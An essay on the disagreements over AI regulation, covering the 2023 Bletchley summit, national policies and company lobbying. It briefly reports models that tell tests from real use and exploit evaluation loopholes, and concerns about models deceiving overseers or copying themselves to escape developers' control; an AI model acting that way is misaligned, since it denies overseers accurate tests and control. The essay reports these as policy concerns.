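# What AI regulation should target: the disagreements over harms, rules and enforcement

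## What are the three disagreements about regulating AI?

AI regulation is the set of laws and rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In October 2023 the British government was preparing to host the first global summit on the subject. It had invited about 100 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners to meet at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November. Support for regulation was already widespread. The European Union was trying to finish its AI Act by the end of the year, the White House was preparing an executive order, and the G7 group of rich democracies was about to start on a code of conduct for AI firms. Large AI companies were also lobbying for regulation, which technology firms had mostly fought in the past.

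The subtitle of The Economist's *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023; in print, *Of evils and evals*) listed three disagreements: what to police, how, and by whom. In the article, the political scientist Henry Farrell saw nothing "approaching consensus as to what the problems are that we need to govern".

The first disagreement is over which harms the rules should prevent. The second is over whether a rule should apply to a particular use of AI, to the underlying model, or to the company that builds the model. The third is over who should check that people obey the rules and act when they don't. A person can have a firm view on one of these questions and none on the others.

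A shooting in Florida shows how distinct the three disagreements are. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A year later, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was investigating whether OpenAI bore criminal responsibility. Uthmeier said that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT about weapons, and about when and where on campus he would meet the most people. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal.

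A legislature that wanted to prevent another such case could target the harm alone, by making it a crime to give a killer substantial help by any means. This is roughly the kind of law Uthmeier hopes to apply. It could regulate the use, by requiring anyone who runs a public chatbot to watch for threats of violence. It could regulate the model, by forbidding developers to release one that fails tests on such requests. Or it could put duties on the company, such as having a written policy on when staff alert the police. OpenAI already decides this for itself, and changed its practice after another shooting, in British Columbia. These rules would apply to different people. A rule about chatbots binds even a small firm that runs its service on another company's model. A rule about models reaches every product built on a model, but it doesn't cover an operator who takes a model that passed the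 tests and removes its safeguards.

The choice among them also leaves open who does the enforcing. So far, prosecutors and courts are handling the Florida case. Besides the criminal investigation, there is a civil suit from Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the dead. According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, her complaint is aimed partly at the model, and she alleges inadequate safety testing and careless handling of GPT-4o. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI on the broader theory that the company is a public nuisance which made deceptive safety claims and built models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). But a legislature could also give the job to an agency with power to fine, or to an outside auditor. Even if the wording of the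 law were the same, the choice of enforcer would affect how the company behaves, because an auditor might read its police-alert policy every year, while a jury would hear about the policy only after a shooting.

### The terms

Most of the argument concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that they or others can adapt them to many tasks. EU law calls them general-purpose AI models. GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through ChatGPT in 2023, is one, while a program that only plays chess is narrow AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". Which models qualify therefore changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but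 has long since been surpassed, so a law about frontier models needs some way to identify the current ones.

The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second without pause, they reach that total in about 12 days. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

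Training compute is also a loose proxy for a model's abilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, said that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, and that models get predictably better at predicting the next word of a text as compute and data grow. But nobody could reliably predict which particular abilities would appear at a given size. Developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run with better prompts, tools such as web browsers, or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data). These methods use a small fraction of the original compute, so they barely change the count of operations.

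A developer trains or substantially modifies a model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT. A firm that sells a legal assistant built on GPT-4 is normally only a deployer, though it comes closer to being a developer if it retrains the model heavily. The distinction determines how many firms a law covers because, as the discussion paper observed, a few well-funded organisations make the best models, while a larger number of smaller ones build products on them.

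Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that a model uses to produce its answers. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. ("Open source" is a stricter term, and people disagree about how much code, data and documentation it requires.) After the Florida shooting, OpenAI gave the police the account it believed to be Ikner's. It could do so because people use ChatGPT through OpenAI's own service. If he had run an open-weight model on his own computer, its developer would have had no account to hand over and could not have withdrawn the model from him or anyone else.

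An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It differs from an audit, which checks whether an organisation or system complies with a standard or procedure. Rules about models depend heavily on evaluations, because without them an enforcer can hardly tell whether a model complies. In 2023 *Of evils and evals* described evaluations as "still more art than science", and the British discussion paper acknowledged that researchers and users frequently found abilities that tests before release had missed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that grew out of the Bletchley summit, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which means a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

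Finally, rules differ in when they apply. Before release, a law can require a developer to run tests, notify an agency, or obtain a licence to train or release the model. After harm occurs, a prosecutor can bring charges or a victim can sue. *AI Regulation is Coming*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that requiring prior approval has historically produced much less innovation, and gave the American telephone network as its example. It suggested that outside high-risk areas, a lighter duty to notify might achieve much the same. Rules that apply only after harm avoid this drawback, but somebody has to get hurt first, and no company could pay enough to compensate the victims of a large enough disaster. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data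 may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### From ChatGPT to the EU deal

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023 asking for a pause in training the largest models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and 15 firms had signed by late October. China presented a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, and President Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. The governments attending the summit on 1 and 2 November issued the Bletchley Declaration. In December, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU member states reached a political deal on the AI Act.

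People still cite the two open letters as evidence of what experts wanted. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who signed on 29 March according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

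The harms in the letter range from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, so it covers both the harms AI already causes and the extreme risks, such as loss of human control, that many of its signatories feared. Its remedies include new regulatory authorities, tracking of capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and certification, and liability for damage. Legislators have argued over most of these ever since. The letter contains no measure of "powerful", so it is hard to tell which training runs would have had to stop. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

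The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, by contrast, addresses only the harm. It holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", in the same class as work against pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day of release, including Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

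The statement's brevity probably explains some of the breadth of its support. It doesn't mention targets or enforcers, so an executive who wanted licences and a professor who wanted a moratorium could both sign it. The press release added that the harms people already suffer from AI need attention. Still, a headline in the Los Angeles Times (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing ploy, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom CSIS quotes, described the general mood as "a full-blown moral panic". A signature shows that someone was willing to publicly treat extinction as a serious risk, but not how likely they thought it was or what law they would have accepted.

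### How one answer limits the next

The three questions are separate, but the answers constrain each other. For example, the British government focused the summit on two kinds of harm, misuse (such as a biological or cyber attack with AI's help) and loss of control over advanced systems. It judged these most likely to arise at the frontier, so it confined the meeting to frontier models and a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies and to each country's domestic process.

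For someone concerned about discrimination in hiring, the obvious target is how AI is used, in this case the employer's decision about a person. Even a small scoring program can reject applicants unfairly, and the amount of compute used to train it doesn't show whether it does. Other harms suggest a different target. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a Senate hearing in July 2023 that within a few years models would be able to supply all the information needed to build biological weapons. A rule about permitted uses would do little to prevent this, since a person planning mass murder is already breaking more serious laws. Anyone who worries mainly about this harm will want to regulate the model or its developer.

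Not everyone drew that inference. *Of evils and evals* reported that technology companies wanted rules confined to extreme risks, and that most of them preferred rules on applications to rules on models. These preferences are hard to reconcile, because nobody would sell an application for helping to make a biological weapon or register one with an agency.

Whatever a rule targets, its enforcer must be able to observe it. Uses of AI tend to leave evidence where they happen. A rejected job applicant can complain, for example, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was already looking at bias in hiring models in 2023. Only people who have access to a model and know how to test it can detect its dangerous abilities. Enforcing a compute threshold requires reports from the developer or from the cloud company that rents out the chips. Enforcing duties on a company requires access to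 its internal documents, which courts can obtain, but usually late. Uthmeier had to subpoena OpenAI's policies and training materials on user threats, and he did so a year after the shooting.

The choice of enforcer also limits what a law can target. If a government has nobody who can test models, a law regulating them will depend on whatever results developers choose to report. That government may do better to regulate something it can count, such as compute, or uses that existing agencies already understand. CSIS put the number of independent regulatory bodies in the United States at about 50. Open-weight models narrow the options further. Before the weights are published, an enforcer can inspect the model or demand changes from a single developer. Afterwards, copies are on private machines, and an agency that wants to stop a dangerous use has to find the user.

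## What did governments want before the Bletchley summit, and what did they agree there?

Most of the governments preparing for Bletchley had an older policy on how people use AI and a newer one, often only months old, on the most capable models. The two could differ on which harms to address, what to regulate and who should enforce the rules, so the same government might sound relaxed about AI in one document and alarmed in another.

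### Britain

Britain set out its older policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented to Parliament on 29 March 2023. She was mostly concerned with familiar harms such as injury, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health. She proposed to regulate how AI is used. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop poses different risks from a similar one that helps to diagnose patients, so regulators should treat them differently. The government also didn't want to label whole sectors as high-risk, because software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, for example, can be fairly harmless even in critical infrastructure.

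Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, would use the powers they already had to apply five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions). The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, but would not introduce that duty if the system worked without it. They ruled out a new AI regulator because they thought it would create confusion and clash with the existing ones.

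Foundation models fit badly into this scheme. The government conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. Both points are reasons not to leave the job to sector regulators, but the government thought it "premature" to act on these models. It feared that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation, so it chose to monitor them and raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

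By the autumn these models had become the main subject. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. Only the developers were testing their models for safety, and he didn't want them "marking their own homework", partly because he believed only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He announced an AI Safety Institute inside government, building on a taskforce that already had £100 million. The institute would test new models for risks ranging from bias to the most extreme.

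He didn't propose a law. Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", he argued, because it made little sense to write laws for something people did not yet fully understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this too bleak the same day in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), because researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and how to reduce its greatest social and ethical risks. I think each man has a point about a different kind of harm.

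Sunak's argument is stronger for dangerous abilities that no model yet has, which legislators can hardly write a test for, than for biased hiring programs, which researchers already knew how to examine. His plan was also weak in practice because the institute relied on companies' agreement to show it new models, and they could legally back out. In late 2026 Britain still has no frontier AI bill, and the institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, still depends on developers' cooperation.

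### The United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. An executive order directs federal agencies, which can use only the powers Congress has already given them. AGORA, a database of AI policy, therefore classes the order as applying mainly to government and not to private firms (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

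Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), covers more harms than either British policy. It lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. For many of these, Biden told agencies to enforce existing law, since firms that use AI must still obey consumer protection and civil rights law.

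Biden went further than Britain on the most capable models. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, he gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met the definition even if they had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

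Such a definition is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. Until the department wrote a better one, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. These included any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

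The reporting rules gave the government information but no power to block a model's release. If testers found that a model could help them design a pathogen, the company had to report the result, but those rules did not stop it from releasing the model.

On 1 November, the day before she joined the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) acknowledged that AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks could endanger humanity. But she asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old man off his healthcare plan is "not existential for him", and gave similar examples of deepfake abuse and wrongful imprisonment. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the full range of risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* described her argument as a more diplomatic version of many civil society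 critics' complaints about the summit's narrow scope.

Harris also announced an American AI Safety Institute. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step because, she said, some technology firms put profit before their customers' wellbeing when governments don't regulate them. She said existing laws already applied to AI companies, but Congress should pass new ones. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the legal reference site Counsel Stack. A later order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

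### The European Union

The EU was the only one of these governments close to passing a comprehensive AI law, and its institutions disagreed about how to regulate AI models. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted uses of AI into tiers of risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version that also put duties on the developers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were later used.

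Under the Parliament's text, developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to vet their training data, document each model and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. National authorities would enforce the rules, with help from a new EU AI Office. The Parliament wanted to regulate models largely because of harms such as discrimination, so a concern with present harms can lead to rules on models as well as on uses.

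Three large member states, France, Germany and Italy, disagreed. In November, after the summit, they circulated a "non-paper", an informal document that governments use in negotiations. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), they opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported their argument that the risks lay in how people apply AI, and that the Act should regulate applications and not "the technology as such". Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model.

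The word "mandatory" overstated what the three governments proposed. Euractiv (2023), which had seen the paper, reported that the codes would carry no sanctions at first. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* described rules that would bind only the companies that signed up to them. The governments' reasoning was close to that of the British white paper and has the same problem, which is that a small firm building a product on someone else's model can test the product but usually can't inspect the training data or repair the model. The Parliament largely won this argument, and since August 2025 the AI Act has put legal duties on developers of general-purpose models.

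### China

China had binding rules on generative AI in force before the summit. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that builds a model for research or for its own use and doesn't offer it to the public.

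Much of China's concern was with what an AI service might tell people. Providers must keep output in line with core socialist values and prevent it from inciting people to subvert the state. They also have duties on discrimination, privacy, intellectual property and false information, several of which resemble EU rules. Providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this worked much like approval before launch. Regulators cleared a first group of chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, at the end of August 2023.

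We can infer little about China's view of extreme risks from these measures, because they placed no obligations on a developer that trained a model with dangerous abilities but kept it from the public. President Xi Jinping came closer to the subject on 18 October, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for keeping AI under human control, testing systems according to their level of risk, and giving developing countries and the United Nations a larger role. It also opposed attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development, a day after the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips.

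The initiative put no obligations on Chinese companies. China has since added more rules for particular services and kinds of content, including compulsory labels on AI-generated material from September 2025.

### The G7

The G7 countries published a code of conduct on 30 October, after talks led by Japan and called the Hiroshima process. It asks organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems to take 11 actions, including testing systems before and after release, publishing reports on what the systems can and can't do, protecting model weights, and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. It lists risks ranging from bias and disinformation to weapons and systems that copy themselves.

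The G7 could agree on such a long list more easily because the code is voluntary. France, Germany and Italy could endorse it and then oppose binding rules for models three weeks later without contradicting themselves. The code is still voluntary in late 2026, though since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body, has published companies' reports on how they follow it.

The table sets out the positions of 2023. The row for France, Germany and Italy dates from November.

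| Government | Harm | Target | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Everyday harms in the white paper; misuse and loss of control at the summit | Uses of AI; voluntary tests of frontier models | Existing regulators; an AI Safety Institute without legal powers |
| United States (executive) | The full range, from fraud and bias to weapons | Uses, through existing law; reports on dual-use foundation models | Existing agencies; the Commerce Department for the reports |
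| European Parliament | Risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Uses, by tier of risk; foundation models | National authorities, with an EU AI Office |
| France, Germany and Italy | Harms from applications | Uses; codes of conduct for foundation models | For the codes, no sanctions at first |
| China | Forbidden content, discrimination, false information | Services offered to the public | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, partly before launch |
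| G7 | The full range, from bias to weapons | Developers of the most advanced systems | None |

### What the summit agreed

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement published by the UK government. New Zealand joined a year later. Before the summit, Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. By CSIS's count, nine of the countries, including Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three main groups in which governments had been discussing AI.

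The declaration covered the harms that both Sunak and Harris had emphasised. The governments agreed that fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content needed urgent attention. They also singled out frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology. But the programme of work at the end of the declaration followed the British scope and dealt only with frontier risk. For the wider harms, the governments mostly welcomed the work of other international bodies.

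The governments at Bletchley agreed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including by testing it. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous abilities. They kept Britain's loose definition of frontier AI and set no measure for deciding which models it covered.

The declaration names no body to enforce it. Each country would develop its own policies, and the governments recognised that these might differ with national circumstances and legal systems. This is probably why such a varied group could agree, since neither the United States nor China had to change a law.

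A smaller group went further on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. It lists neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe to do so. The companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models.

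This plan gave most of the work to the few countries with leading developers, above all the United States. It also left open what would happen after a bad result, since the participants set no pass mark and no company promised to hold back a model that did poorly.

The discussions behind these texts went further. As chair of the meeting, the UK government published short summaries of eight roundtables in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which were not statements of its own policy. They give themes agreed with each session's chair but no votes or speakers' names, so it's unclear how widely each view was held. Participants in the session on misuse concluded that models such as GPT-4 made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people. Those discussing loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule it out for future ones.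 Their summary lists greater restrictions, or even a pause in some frontier development, as possible responses. Participants in the session on society called the threat to democracy and human rights "existential", and their proposed remedy was to make better use of existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property.

Donelan chaired the session on what developers should do. According to its summary, company safety policies are only a starting point, and governments still have to write their own standards and rules. Seven months earlier her white paper had called specific action on foundation models premature, and less than a week earlier Sunak had advised against rushing. Participants in the scientists' session wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that sell AI. Licensing was on the agenda of the session for national policymakers, but the published points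 don't mention it. Perhaps nobody pressed for it or the participants couldn't agree.

Other proposals went onto a list for the next summits, in South Korea and France. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants wanted to turn the voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested that governments should in certain cases presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, so that it would have to pass checks before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set limits on how often a system may fail. These proposals would have created rules for a regulator to enforce. The governments did commission a scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, so that later summits could start from the same evidence.

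Delegates paid little attention to states as a source of danger. CSIS observed that the cybersecurity talks seemed limited to non-state attackers, whereas much of the worry in Washington was about China, including industrial espionage against AI laboratories. Arguing about that would have been awkward with China present. The chair's summary mentioned military AI only briefly, noting that it was not the main subject on either day. Harris had announced at the embassy the day before that 30 countries had joined an American-led commitment on the responsible military use of AI.

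## What rules did AI companies ask for, and whom would those rules have helped?

The companies that accepted outside testing at Bletchley had asked legislators for quite different laws in the previous six months. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted governments to license the most powerful models. IBM wanted rules for particular uses and saw no need for a new agency. Google preferred to spread oversight across many regulators. A group of investors and start-ups suspected that regulation would mainly protect the large companies asking for it.

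### Licences or existing regulators

OpenAI and IBM set out their disagreement before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Under questioning he was more definite. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke their licences. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would then check the results.

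Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that training compute would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but that he would prefer a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could already do. He thought getting there might take a long time, so GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling, would probably not have needed a licence.

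In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), IBM's chief privacy and trust officer said it would be "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications. She compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to build a desk or an aeroplane, though the rules for aeroplanes are not mainly about wrenches. Her "precision regulation" would define the riskiest uses, such as decisions on credit or police investigations, and make companies test those systems for bias and assess their effects on the public. Her plan also placed one duty on developers, to disclose how they had built a model, how well it performed and what data they had used.

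When Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an AI agency, she replied, "I don't think so." She was less sure about licences and said some tools might need them. She argued that existing regulators could act immediately in their own fields. But she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that they were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, so her plan also depended on Congress acting. Montgomery (2023) wrote in The Hill that a few large companies should not end up controlling AI.

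Microsoft backed OpenAI nine days after the hearing, when its president, Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's licences in *Governing AI* (2023) and set out a more detailed scheme. Existing law would cover applications, so a bank barred from discriminating in mortgage lending could not use AI to do so. A new agency would license the most capable models. Their developers would have to announce large training runs in advance, look for dangerous abilities, bring in outside testers and pass several checkpoints. The data centres that trained or ran these models would also need licences. Like Altman, Smith considered compute a flawed measure, and he suggested starting with a compute threshold but soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

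Google wanted a "spoke-and-hub" system in the United States, with many agencies sharing the work of regulating AI, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech Companies Want AI Regulation* (2023). Smith approvingly quoted Google's advice that governments should direct sector regulators to update their rules for AI. The two companies therefore agreed on how to regulate applications but disagreed over whether powerful models needed their own regulator.

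Anthropic's proposals followed from the warning about biological weapons that Dario Amodei gave senators in July. He wanted new models to pass demanding safety tests before release, some run by outside organisations and government security experts. He also asked for better protection of chips and model weights, and for public money to improve the tests, because he thought the science behind them was immature.

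Meta had more to lose from licences than most of its rivals because it was publishing its models' weights. That July it released Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. A licensing agency could have forbidden such a release. Bloomberg found that Meta had largely stayed quiet about the EU's AI Act, but in late October its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry.

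After Biden signed his executive order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to him raising similar concerns. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of Mistral, the French developer that had just joined the Bletchley testing plan, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned governments against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy", according to a Washington Post report reproduced in Slashdot's *Big Tech Wants AI Regulation. The Rest of Silicon Valley is Skeptical*. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said the big AI companies did not speak for most of the people who built the industry.

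This complaint applies rather weakly to the executive order. The order's reporting rules could not stop a release, and probably no general-purpose model was yet large enough to fall under them. The investors had reason to worry that the Commerce Department would later write a broader definition, but their complaint applies much better to the licences that Altman and Smith wanted.

### Did large companies want to shut out rivals?

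Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns government intervention to its own advantage. Critics first point to the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. A large developer and a small one may need similar tests, paperwork and legal advice, but the large one can spread the cost over far more revenue. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in 2023, more than many start-ups employ.

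The argument also depends on who writes the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions common in AI that make regulatory capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Legislators who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for the companies the rules would cover.

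At the Senate hearing, Altman offered to send the senators a list of dangerous abilities and tests. Senator John Kennedy asked if he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman replied that he loved his job and offered to recommend other people. Smith promised that Microsoft would help governments choose the threshold for licences. These offers were not improper, and the senators needed advice, but a company that helps choose the threshold, the tests and the officials has a lot of influence over which of its competitors will struggle.

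The table gives the likely commercial effects of the main proposals. These are inferred from each proposal's terms, since nobody has been able to measure the effects of laws that did not pass.

| Proposal | Who would have carried the cost | Who would probably have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful models (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Frontier developers, and newcomers trying to catch up with them | Developers that already had safety staff and contacts in government |
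| Licences for data centres (Microsoft) | Cloud companies, and developers who publish weights for anyone to run | Large cloud companies, including Microsoft |
| Rules for high-risk uses (IBM) | Banks, employers and other deployers | Companies that sell models, whether or not they publish the weights |
| Few or no new rules (many investors and start-ups) | People harmed by AI that existing law doesn't cover | Start-ups and their investors, but also the large developers |

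The best-documented evidence of corporate influence comes from Brussels. The European Commission's 2021 draft did not mention generative AI. According to Bloomberg, draft amendments that companies sent to legislators show that IBM wanted to exclude general-purpose AI from the law and that Microsoft wanted its customers to carry out the regulatory checks. In 2022 EU governments began to consider rules for all general-purpose AI, largely at the urging of France (which was opposing such rules by November 2023). OpenAI's head of public policy then met officials, and the company sent them a paper in which it expressed concern that some proposals might cover all its general-purpose systems "by default".

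A week after asking the Senate for licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, accused him of "attempting blackmail". Altman clarified his remarks the next day, and the two later said they agreed about regulation. Several officials working on the Act told Bloomberg that calling for oversight in America earned the companies good publicity while they tried to weaken the European law.

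The companies mostly asked for weaker rules, which would have helped smaller developers as well, so this lobbying does not show that they wanted strict rules to keep rivals out. Microsoft's amendment is a partial exception because it would have moved work from the maker of a model to the firms that build on it, many of which are small. OpenAI's two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Altman wanted strict rules for models that did not exist yet, while the European Parliament wanted rules for products that OpenAI was already selling. He may well have been sincere about the future danger, but he gave up very little by supporting a licence his company didn't yet need.

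*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues, suggests that weak rules are the more common worry. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence the topics that policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews show what these experts believed about industry's methods but not how often those methods changed a law, and 17 interviews are too few to estimate how widely experts hold these views.

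Altman's main reply to the charge was that the licences he proposed would apply to very few companies. He told the Senate that new laws should not stop small companies, open-source projects or researchers from innovating. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Under this plan, OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need a licence, while a start-up selling an application built on GPT-4 would not have needed one.

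The exemption is less help to a start-up that wants to compete directly with OpenAI, because it would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. Altman also said that a compute threshold might have to come down as developers found more efficient methods, which could bring smaller companies under the licensing rules. A start-up that never trains a large model may still depend on someone else's open-weight model. If the agency stopped Meta from publishing one, that start-up would lose its supplier, even if it had never dealt with the agency.

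The other reply is that a rule can be a good idea even if a company profits from it. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University with no large AI company to protect, wanted stricter rules than Altman did. He proposed a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company released a system to 100 million people, and an agency with the authority to recall systems afterwards. The people who accused OpenAI of self-interest also had interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and Meta's strategy was to publish its models. Knowing who would profit is a good reason to look closely at a proposal's details, particularly the threshold, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real or whether the rule would reduce it.

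### How the companies' positions changed by 2026

Altman testified in the Senate again on 8 May 2025, when Republicans controlled it and the main subject was competition with China. He now said that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). He still wanted "sensible regulation", but only if it "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Smith had endorsed Altman's proposal for licences two years earlier, but in *Transcript* (2025), Cristiano Lima-Strong described both men as urging senators to take a hands-off approach.

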